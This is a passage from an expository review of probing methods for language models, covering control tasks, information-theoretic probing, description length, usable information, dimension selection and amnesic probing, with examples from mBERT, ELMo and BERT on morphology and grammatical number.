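How well a probe can do on a control task also depends on how many test words it saw in training. Hewitt and Liang note that this sets a ceiling. If a share *s* of the test tokens are words from the training set, and guessing is right with probability *c* on the others, the highest accuracy to expect is

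$$s + (1 - s)\,c$$

In a hypothetical test set, 80 percent of the tokens are familiar words and the most common label covers half the items. A probe that memorizes the labels of familiar words and guesses the most common label for the rest could reach an accuracy of at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 percent.

The 247 tasks never use the same word form as a target in both training and test, so *s* is zero. The probe may memorize the label of every training word, but the random label of a new word is independent of those labels. The best it can do is always give the most common label, so if the random labels are as unevenly distributed as the real ones, control accuracy should be close to the majority baseline. Selectivity would then be the probe's accuracy minus the majority baseline, about 49 points for mBERT, so running the control task on these datasets would add almost no information.

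A control task is worth running on datasets that allow overlap, such as those of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and of Mikhailov and colleagues. Li and Subramani's data must also have a lot of overlap, because otherwise their probes could not have predicted the random labels as well as they did.

Even if the training and test sets share no words, they can share endings, so a probe can still carry a label over from *talossa* to *autossa*. The standard control task can't detect this, because it gives the two words unrelated labels. A researcher could instead draw a random label for each final subword, so that every word ending in *ssa* had the same one. The probe's accuracy on these labels would measure how well it can memorize endings.

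But that version would have the same weakness as the lemma test. Where each ending has one meaning, a probe can also look up the real case label from the ending, so selectivity could be near zero even if the model grouped all inessive forms together. The comparison would be more informative for endings with several meanings, where only the real task requires context.

### Objections to control tasks

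Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs a controlled baseline but reject the control task as that baseline. The English word *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, which removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary. The ideal probe for a control task is a table that lists each word's label in the training data and gives new words the most common label, so it needs no training.

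That is a fair description, but a control task is supposed to measure memorization, and learning a lookup table takes only memorization. A more natural task would let the model's knowledge of grammar help, so the result would no longer measure the probe alone. The lack of ambiguity also matters less for morphology than the example of *love* suggests, since few words in the treebanks behind the 247 tasks are ambiguous.

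Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalize memorization, when knowing a language involves remembering words as well as following rules. German speakers, for example, remember the gender of many nouns. The answer depends on whether the model or the probe memorized the information. If mBERT learned the gender of *Mann* from raw text, a probe may read it from the vector without having seen the noun in its own training data. Selectivity is meant to discount only what the probe learned from its labels.

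Still, the objection has some force when researchers use selectivity to choose a probe. Suppose a model stores gender word by word, with masculine nouns scattered among feminine ones in the vector space. A probe too weak to memorize may also be too weak to find that pattern, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't encode gender. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the most accurate probe available, and they take the mistakes with names like *Systems* as an argument for better probes. But Hewitt and Liang's large and small probes differ in accuracy by about a tenth of a point, which is too little to show which one more faithfully reflects what the model encodes.

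The deeper disagreement is about whether "the vectors encode the property" and "the probe learned the task" are really alternatives. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it by splitting the probe's loss, the penalty it incurs for giving low probability to the right label, into three parts:

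$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, and *I(T;R)* is how much the vector reduces that uncertainty. The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities *q* are from the true ones, *p*. The loss can be low because the vectors are informative or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely, and the loss alone does not show how much each contributed. This supports the distinction, although fitting the true probabilities closely is not quite the same as memorizing labels.

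Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which keeps the real labels and replaces the vectors with less informative ones. They derived nearly identical errors for the two methods and reported that the methods agree closely in practice, but the evidence for this agreement is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings on mBERT, the rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The correlations between accuracy and loss in the same experiment were about as low.

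Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. The labels were drawn without using the vectors, but each label belongs to a word, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem with GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word, in *Probing via Prompting*. Instead of adding a classifier, they trained a short sequence of vectors that, placed before the input, would make GPT-2 itself output the label. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

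| Method | Real tags, normal GPT-2 | Random tags, normal GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On normal GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, so by Hewitt and Liang's criterion it is the worst of the three methods. But when GPT-2's weights are random, prompting is barely better than always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues explain this contradiction by noting that control accuracy also falls when the weights are random. If the probe alone learned the random tags, it should do equally well on any vectors.

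GPT-2 can't have learned the random tags in pre-training, so the probe must learn the link between word and tag during its own training. The pre-trained model contributes a vector from which the word is easy to recognize. Control accuracy therefore measures the probe and the vectors together. Random weights don't always lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did better on random tags with the untrained LSTM than with ELMo, though the untrained LSTM still received ELMo's trained word vectors. Li and colleagues also trained every method for only one pass through the data, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

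The objection matters little when a researcher compares two probes on the same vectors, because both have the same access to word identity. It matters more for comparisons between layers or models. In the smaller BERT, almost all of the increase in selectivity for inflection came from lower accuracy on the control task, but someone who saw only the selectivity scores would probably have attributed it to higher accuracy on inflection.

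## The view that probing estimates information

Pimentel and colleagues, who object to control tasks, disagree with Hewitt and Liang about what a probe is for. They use a probe to estimate how much a vector reduces uncertainty about a label, so a weak probe gives an estimate that is too low. This gives probing a well-defined quantity to measure, but it also leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that measuring it reveals very little about the model.

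### From cross-entropy to information

The uncertainty about a label *T*, before anyone looks at the vector, is its entropy:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

If half the verbs in a task are past and half present, the entropy of tense is 1 bit. With three past verbs for every present one, it is 0.81 bits, because the tense is easier to guess. Eighteen equally common cases have an entropy of 4.17 bits.

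Let *R* be the vector, and *H(T|R)* the average uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute *H(T|R)* directly, because that would take the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe supplies its own probabilities *q* instead. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q* for the correct label over the test items, and it splits into two parts:

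$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

This is the formula that Zhu and Rudzicz used, in a shorter form, and its last term is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as *H(T|R)*, and subtracting it from the entropy gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose a tense task has equally many past and present verbs, and a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, about what it would get by always giving the correct label a probability of 81 percent. The vectors then contain at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about tense. If a larger probe gets the cross-entropy down to 0.2 bits, they contain at least 0.8. The second bound is closer to the real value because the smaller probe failed to extract some of the information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore prefer the best-performing probe, whatever its size. For each estimate,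 they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on development data.

The bound depends on a probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose two probes are each right on 90 percent of the balanced tense items. The first always gives its answer a probability of 90 percent, so its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits and the lower bound on the information is 0.53 bits. The second always gives its answer a probability of 99.9 percent. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that this probe's is 0.998 bits, which leaves a bound of only 0.002 bits. An even more overconfident probe would produce a negative bound, which is true but useless because mutual information can't be below zero.

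### Why the vectors cannot contain more than the sentence

A model computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else. Anyone who has the sentence could run mBERT on it and get the same vectors, so the vectors can't tell them anything about the label that the sentence didn't already determine. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality: for any function *f*,

$$I(T; f(S)) \leq I(T; S)$$

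where *S* is the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues go a step further. They assume that the model never gives the same vector to two different words in context. In that case someone could, in principle, work out from the vector which sentence it came from, and nothing has been lost either. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about case or tense as the sentence does.

The assumption looked mild in 2020, and there is now a proof for a related kind of model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in models that read from left to right, different texts lead to different vectors at the last position with probability one, both with random initial weights and after any finite amount of training. They also made billions of comparisons across six such models and found no two texts with the same vector. The proof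 doesn't cover masked language models, but these have much the same components, so the assumption probably holds for them too.

This seriously weakens the claim that high probing scores show a model "knows" morphology, if knowing means containing information. An mBERT with random weights would contain as much information about Finnish case as the trained one, as long as its vectors are also distinct. Yet a small probe is far more accurate on the trained model's vectors, and mutual information can't explain the difference.

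The advice to use ever better probes has the same problem. A perfect probe could reconstruct the sentence from the vector and then analyze its grammar from scratch. Its score would measure how predictable Finnish case is from Finnish sentences, and would be the same for any model that gave different sentences different vectors.

### Gain over a word-type baseline

For their own baseline, Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and use a control function *c*, which turns the vector of a word in context into something less informative, such as a static vector for the word type. The gain is the information that this step throws away:

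$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

To estimate it, they trained one set of probes on mBERT's vectors and another on static vectors, then subtracted the mBERT probes' cross-entropy from that of the static probes. They did this for parts of speech in UD treebanks of eleven languages. The two static baselines were fastText and one-hot vectors. The one-hot vectors identify the word type but, unlike fastText, contain nothing about its spelling. All figures except the word counts are in bits.

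| Language | Training words | Entropy of the label | Left with mBERT | Left with fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
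| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

mBERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than fastText's in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 9 percent of the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues infer that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, so context has little to add. On a task that depends more on context, naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head, mBERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by 12 percent of the entropy in English and by less elsewhere.

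The negative gains are impossible in theory, because a word's vector in context determines which word it is. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to probes that learned from limited data and didn't get equally close to the true probabilities. The difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound, so it can be too high or too low. Small treebanks don't fully explain the negative gains, since Finnish has one despite its 162,584 training words.

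The last two columns show how large this effect is. In theory, a word's fastText embedding can't contain more information about the label than the word's identity does. In Basque, however, a probe on fastText leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label, while a probe on word identity leaves 0.80. A probe that has only the identity can't use it to label a word that wasn't in the training data, but a probe on fastText can often predict the label from the spelling. So these estimates measure how easily a probe can learn the labels from a limited number of examples at least as much as they measure information.

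### What gain would show about syncretic forms

With perfect probes, the gain over a word-type baseline would equal *I(T;S|W)*, the information that the sentence *S* adds about the feature value *T* once the word *W* is known. This is zero for English *walked* and Finnish *talossa* ("in the house"), because the form alone determines the tense or case. It would be 1 bit for English *read* if the present and past were equally common and the context always showed which was meant.

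Context can add even less information about morphological features than about parts of speech. In the treebanks of the 42 languages, 6.5 percent of words are ambiguous. Even if each of these had two equally likely values, context could add at most 0.065 bits per word on average. A model that resolved every syncretic form and a model that resolved none would differ by less than a tenth of a bit, about the size of the errors in the part-of-speech table. A small average gain is therefore no evidence that a model ignores context. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to compute the gain for ambiguous words alone or choose a task with many ambiguous words, such as German noun case.

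The accuracy figures from the 247 tasks fit this. A probe that had the possible labels for every form but ignored context would get about half of the ambiguous words wrong, lowering its accuracy by roughly three points if the tasks are as ambiguous as the treebanks. mBERT's lead over fastText was seven points, so at least half of it must come from words whose form alone determines the label. For those words, mBERT can't have provided more information than fastText, only information that was easier for a small probe to use.

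### Description length

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model might make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. Voita and Titov (2020) had just proposed a way to do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a good probe, each label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives it. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total also includes the bits needed to get it to him.

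One way to pay that cost is to send the probe. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution *α* over the probe's weights. Alice then describes the trained weights by a second distribution, *β*, which is wide for weights that needn't be exact. The total is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \parallel \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\beta} \sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid r_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Training minimizes their sum, which removes every unit of the probe that takes at least as many bits to encode as it saves on the labels.

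The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retraining on everything sent so far before each new block. In an invented tense task with 2,000 balanced items, the first 100 labels take 100 bits. If a probe trained on those has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, the next 300 labels take 180 bits, and if a probe trained on 400 labels reaches 0.3, the remaining 1,600 take 480. The total is 760 bits. With other vectors, the probe might learn nothing from 100 labels and reach only 0.5 bits after 400, for a total of 1,200. Even if both sets of vectors gave the same accuracy after training on all 2,000 labels, the second set would have a longer code because it is much harder to learn from.

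Voita and Titov tested this on English parts of speech in ELMo. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and they used the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
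| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. The variational code gave similar totals and traced the difference to the size of the probe. At that layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but kept 214 and 137 for the random ones. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random tags at the embedding layer, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. Researchers who use code length don't have to choose a probe size first, which avoids much of the earlier disagreement over simple and complex probes.

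Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. Using a different probe and corpus, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones. Accuracy at predicting parts of speech from the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but code length grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

A short code is good evidence against word-by-word memorization, since a list with one arbitrary entry per word can't be compressed much. It is weaker evidence against memorized endings, because a rule like "words ending in *ssa* are inessive" is also short. Total code length grows with the number of labelled items, so it can't be compared between datasets of different sizes. The 247 tasks all have 2,000 training items, so they would suit this measure well after adjusting for their different numbers of values.

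### Usable information beyond a baseline

Another reply to the data-processing argument is to change the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from encrypted messages. An encrypted battle plan has high mutual information with the plan itself, but it is worthless to an enemy who can't decipher it. Usable information counts only what some chosen family of predictors *V*, such as all linear probes, can extract:

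$$I_V(R \to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T \mid R)$$

Here *H_V(T|R)* is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach. If the family contains every possible function, the information measure based on this quantity equals ordinary mutual information.

Mutual information and linearly usable information can differ completely, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also points out for labels stored in a highly nonlinear form. Suppose two numbers in a vector, each as often positive as negative, have the same sign for past verbs and opposite signs for present ones. Together they contain 1 bit of information about tense. A linear probe can extract none of it, because neither number alone indicates tense and a weighted sum can't compare their signs. A model that replaced them with a single number, positive for past and negative for present,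 would add 1 bit of linearly usable information but no mutual information. Processing can therefore increase usable information, so it makes sense again to ask what mBERT contributes.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used the idea to correct the comparison with a baseline. Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the model's, which can be badly misleading for ambiguous words. In an invented task with balanced tenses, one verb in ten is ambiguous, like *read*. The baseline, a static vector, identifies the tense of the other nine, so it provides 0.9 bits. A model whose vectors record only the tense of the ambiguous verbs provides 0.1 bits. Subtraction gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, although the model provides exactly the information the baseline lacks.

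Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline vector *B* joined to the model's vector, and the other receives *B* joined to a row of zeros:

$$I_V(R \to T \mid B) = H_V(T \mid B) - H_V(T \mid B, R)$$

In the invented task, the first probe extracts the full 1 bit and the second extracts 0.9 bits, so the model is credited with 0.1 bits. The gain that Pimentel and colleagues define should in theory have the same value, but they estimate it by simply subtracting, which works only if the model's vectors still contain everything in the baseline in a form the probe can use.

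Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text, with the embedding layer as the baseline. For detailed part-of-speech tags, which distinguish plural from singular nouns and past from present verbs, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, an English masked language model, subtraction made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Most of what faded was already available from the embedding layer, and the part that depends on context remained usable much deeper in the network. Probing accuracy may likewise fall across a model's layers while its ability to resolve syncretic forms stays steady.

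Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of probe family open. They regard that choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property. This is reasonable for someone who has such a hypothesis, but it means that a vector has no single amount of usable information.

Pimentel soon revised the original position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) limit the training data instead of the probe. They measure how much the vectors reduce the cross-entropy of a learner that has seen *N* labeled examples. This reduction is zero before the first example and can be negative when the learner generalizes wrongly from too few examples. As the number of examples grows without limit, it approaches mutual information if the learner is flexible enough, and usable information otherwise.

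They plotted this for growing samples of UD treebanks in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, mBERT was about as informative as fastText about parts of speech. When grammatical relations in English were labeled from very few examples, BERT and similar models did worse than using no vectors, while fastText already helped. So by 2021 both sides agreed that probing should measure ease of extraction, but they still disagreed about whether to define it by the probe's form, its length or its data.

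A gain in bits is hard to interpret without a scale. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) places each score between a floor, what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, what the full input could predict, and measures the share of this gap that the model covers. Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested them on a different kind of data. There the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gap also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the model covered about 95 percent of it both times. Without the floor and ceiling, the lower gain would look like a failure of the model.

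Garg's experiments don't involve morphology, but the same correction would help when comparing languages. A gain of 0.05 bits is most of what context can add in a language where the maximum is 0.06 bits, but only a tenth of it where the maximum is 0.5. The maximum is hard to estimate for real text, because researchers have to train another model to find out how well the full sentence predicts the label. If that model is poor, the estimated maximum will be too low and the probed model will look better than it is.

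### How many dimensions it takes

Estimates of information can also show how a feature is spread over the dimensions of a vector, which are the individual numbers in it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to find the few dimensions that together contain the most information about a feature. There are too many combinations to try them all. Even adding the best remaining dimension one at a time, up to 50, would require training more than 37,000 ordinary probes for a single feature in mBERT.

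Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value *v* of a feature, it fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the vectors of the words with that value. It then uses Bayes' rule to label a new vector *h*:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'} p(h \mid v')\,p(v')}$$

A Gaussian consists of a mean for each dimension and a covariance for each pair. To get the probe for a subset of dimensions, one deletes the means and covariances that involve the others. It therefore takes little computation to test every candidate dimension at each step and keep the one that most raises the probability of the correct labels.

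The researchers applied the method to the last layer of mBERT and to fastText in their 36 languages. About 35 of mBERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find on any feature, compared with about 10 for fastText. Two mBERT dimensions largely separate the English past from the present. The two best fastText dimensions accounted for 31 percent of a feature's entropy on average, about twice as much as mBERT's best two, but with 50 dimensions fastText was only five percentage points ahead. FastText still did better on most features, though not on animacy, gender or number.

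Each figure is a lower bound, so a higher figure for fastText doesn't mean that it contains more morphology than mBERT. The bound is loose where the vectors don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that many dimensions don't. If mBERT's vectors fit the assumption less well, its bounds will be lower for that reason alone. The probe is also large. For a feature with two values, it estimates almost 600,000 means and covariances, while the probe that Acs and colleagues used has about 40,000 adjustable numbers.

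Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the Gaussian probe with a linear probe that works on any subset of dimensions. At each training step, the program draws a random subset and sets the other dimensions to zero, while also learning which dimensions to draw more often. They compared this probe with the Gaussian probe and with a linear probe trained on whole vectors, using 29 feature-language pairs in mBERT. The table gives the estimated information as a share of the entropy, averaged over randomly chosen subsets of dimensions.

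| Dimensions | Gaussian probe | Ordinary linear probe | Latent-variable probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 768 (all) | −1,067.08 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The Gaussian probe's numbers are hugely negative because it assigns high probability to wrong answers. It was often more accurate than the new probe, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. When dimensions were selected for each probe, the Gaussian probe did slightly better with very few dimensions but fell far behind as more were added.

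For six of the combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a fresh probe for every random subset. Fifty random dimensions accounted for 36 percent of the entropy, 250 for 70 percent, and all 768 for 81 percent. So a random third of the vector contains most of what a linear probe can extract from the whole. The 35 dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found are sufficient, but the information is also present in other dimensions, so deleting those 35 would probably leave much of it.

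Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, also pointed out that researchers had been judging a ranking of dimensions by the accuracy of the same probe that produced it, so a good probe could make a bad ranking look good. They paired each probe with several rankings in nine languages, three layers and 13 features (counting part of speech). In some cases the Gaussian probe with a random ranking, or one that put the worst dimensions first, was more accurate than a linear probe with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity once it received more than a few dimensions, which suggests that it was memorizing words. Its ranking still seemed to be the best for small sets of dimensions, even when the linear probe used it. The estimate of 35 dimensions therefore depends on the Gaussian probe's strengths and weaknesses,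 but the general finding that a few dimensions give a probe much of its accuracy does not.

### Whether languages share dimensions

If mBERT represented number the same way in French and Russian, the most informative dimensions should be the same in both. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, using the latent-variable method on 43 languages and 14 categories. They split the data by lemma, a stricter rule than the one used for the 247 tasks. For each category, they selected the 50 most informative dimensions in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared.

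On average the overlap was about 20 percent, or ten dimensions out of 50. Two random selections from 768 would share about three. The table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant:

| Feature | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa, base | XLM-RoBERTa, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 8% | 23% | 12% |

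Overlap was more common between closely related languages and between languages with a lot of training text. It was generally lower for features with many values, which may partly explain the low figures for case.

Antverg and Belinkov found much more overlap with a simpler ranking, which compares the average vectors of words with different values. In mBERT's seventh layer, Spanish and French shared 70 of their 100 best dimensions for number, where chance would give 13. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed such agreement. In XLM-RoBERTa, the rankings overlapped at least as much as chance would predict for every pair they compared, including pairs of different features. Some of its dimensions seem to be informative about many things, so a shared dimension isn't necessarily a shared representation of number.

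The number of dimensions that encode a feature also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors in the same way would not change their mutual information with the feature or their linearly usable information about it, but it could spread the feature from two dimensions over all 768. Two languages could therefore encode grammatical number along the same direction even if that direction has components in hundreds of dimensions and no small set of them stands out.

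## The view that knowledge requires use by the model

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a vector, but the model's later layers may not use that information. Measures of code length and usable information have the same limit. The most demanding of the four views requires evidence that the model relies on the feature. If BERT knows that *boys* is plural, erasing that information from its vectors should make the model worse at choosing between *sing* and *sings*.

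In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) use "encoding" for the part of the vector space from which a probe can read a feature. An encoding is functional if the model uses it to make predictions and spurious if the model doesn't. A probe can reach high accuracy on either kind.

### Features that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode a feature even when it is useless for their task. The networks had to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers selected, from 392,702 training pairs, the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose the answer.

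They trained several small networks on these pairs, and others on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to predict the tense of the main verb from each sentence's vector. They repeated the experiment with the number of the subject and of the object. These are the results for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence:

| Feature | Probe accuracy when the feature varied in training | Probe accuracy when it was constant |
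|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The majority baseline is 50 percent. Across all networks and features, holding a feature constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Memorized words can't explain this, because the probe's training and test sentences had different target words.

Much of the information came from the static word vectors the networks started with. When the LSTM started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. But even then, varying tense in training made almost no difference.

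Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. This letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect its presence from the network's vectors well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors preserved less of this information, so larger networks may preserve it partly because they have spare capacity.

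In the tense experiment, the automatic tense labels agreed with an established set only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data. Unlike the networks in these experiments, a masked language model such as BERT has to restore inflected words in all kinds of sentences, so almost any morphological feature will help it somewhere. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that mBERT doesn't use case or number, but they do show that a probe's accuracy can't establish whether a model uses a feature.

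### Erasing a property by projection

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes it by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting the direction the probe uses.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers and that a linear probe for grammatical number used the weights *θ* = (3, 4), with positive scores for plural and negative ones for singular. *Boys* is at (2, 1) and scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. *Boy* is at (−1, −3) and scores −15. The researcher subtracts from each vector *h* the part that lies along *θ*:

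$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

Here ‖*θ*‖² is 25. For *boys*, the formula subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). For *boy*, it adds 0.6 × (3, 4), which gives the same point. The probe now gives both words a score of zero.

One projection may not be enough. If *girls* is at (5, 0), it ends up at (3.2, −2.4), which is farther out on the same line. If plurals generally ended up farther out than singulars, a new probe could still separate them. The researcher therefore trains another probe on the projected vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does appreciably better than the majority baseline. In two dimensions, a second projection would leave only zeros, but BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so much more can remain.

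Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of the English BERT and had the model predict each word from the altered vector. The words weren't masked, so the unaltered model was right 94 percent of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after random deletion | Word prediction after deleting the property |
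|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the head | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words. The test provides little evidence about a word's relation to its head, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random harms prediction almost as much as removing that relation. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can detect but the model doesn't need at that point. The probe found the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 59 percent, but word prediction improved slightly when the property was removed.

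That result concerns only the last step, from the final vectors to the predicted word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. They masked the words and deleted the boundary information from earlier layers, and deletions in the middle of the network did the most damage. Whether a property is useful can therefore depend on the layer.

When words were masked, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as *the* fell from 82 to 17 percent without broad part-of-speech information, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. The model often predicted a noun or verb where a short grammatical word belonged, for instance *rotate* instead of *and*.

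Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with the damage from deletion. But with only six properties, the correlation would have had to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. The properties also required very different numbers of deletions, and Elazar and colleagues decline to rank them by importance. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that decodable information can go unused than the correlation is.

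### How BERT uses grammatical number

Predicting words in general draws on many kinds of information at once, so Lasri and colleagues chose a task that a model can't solve without one particular feature, grammatical number. The task is to make English verbs agree with their subjects. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT succeeds if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. To do this reliably, it has to use the number of *boy* rather than that of *keys*, which is closer to the gap. English number is only singular or plural, which keeps the analysis simple. BERT was already known to do well on this task, so it must be using number, and the remaining problem is to find out which encoding it uses.

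The researchers took their sentences from Wikipedia and began with linear probes, which recovered number almost perfectly from the vectors of nouns and visible verbs at every layer. At a masked verb, the embedding layer contains no information about number, because the same mask symbol replaces both *goes* and *go*. That information builds up at the masked position over the first seven layers as it arrives from the rest of the sentence.

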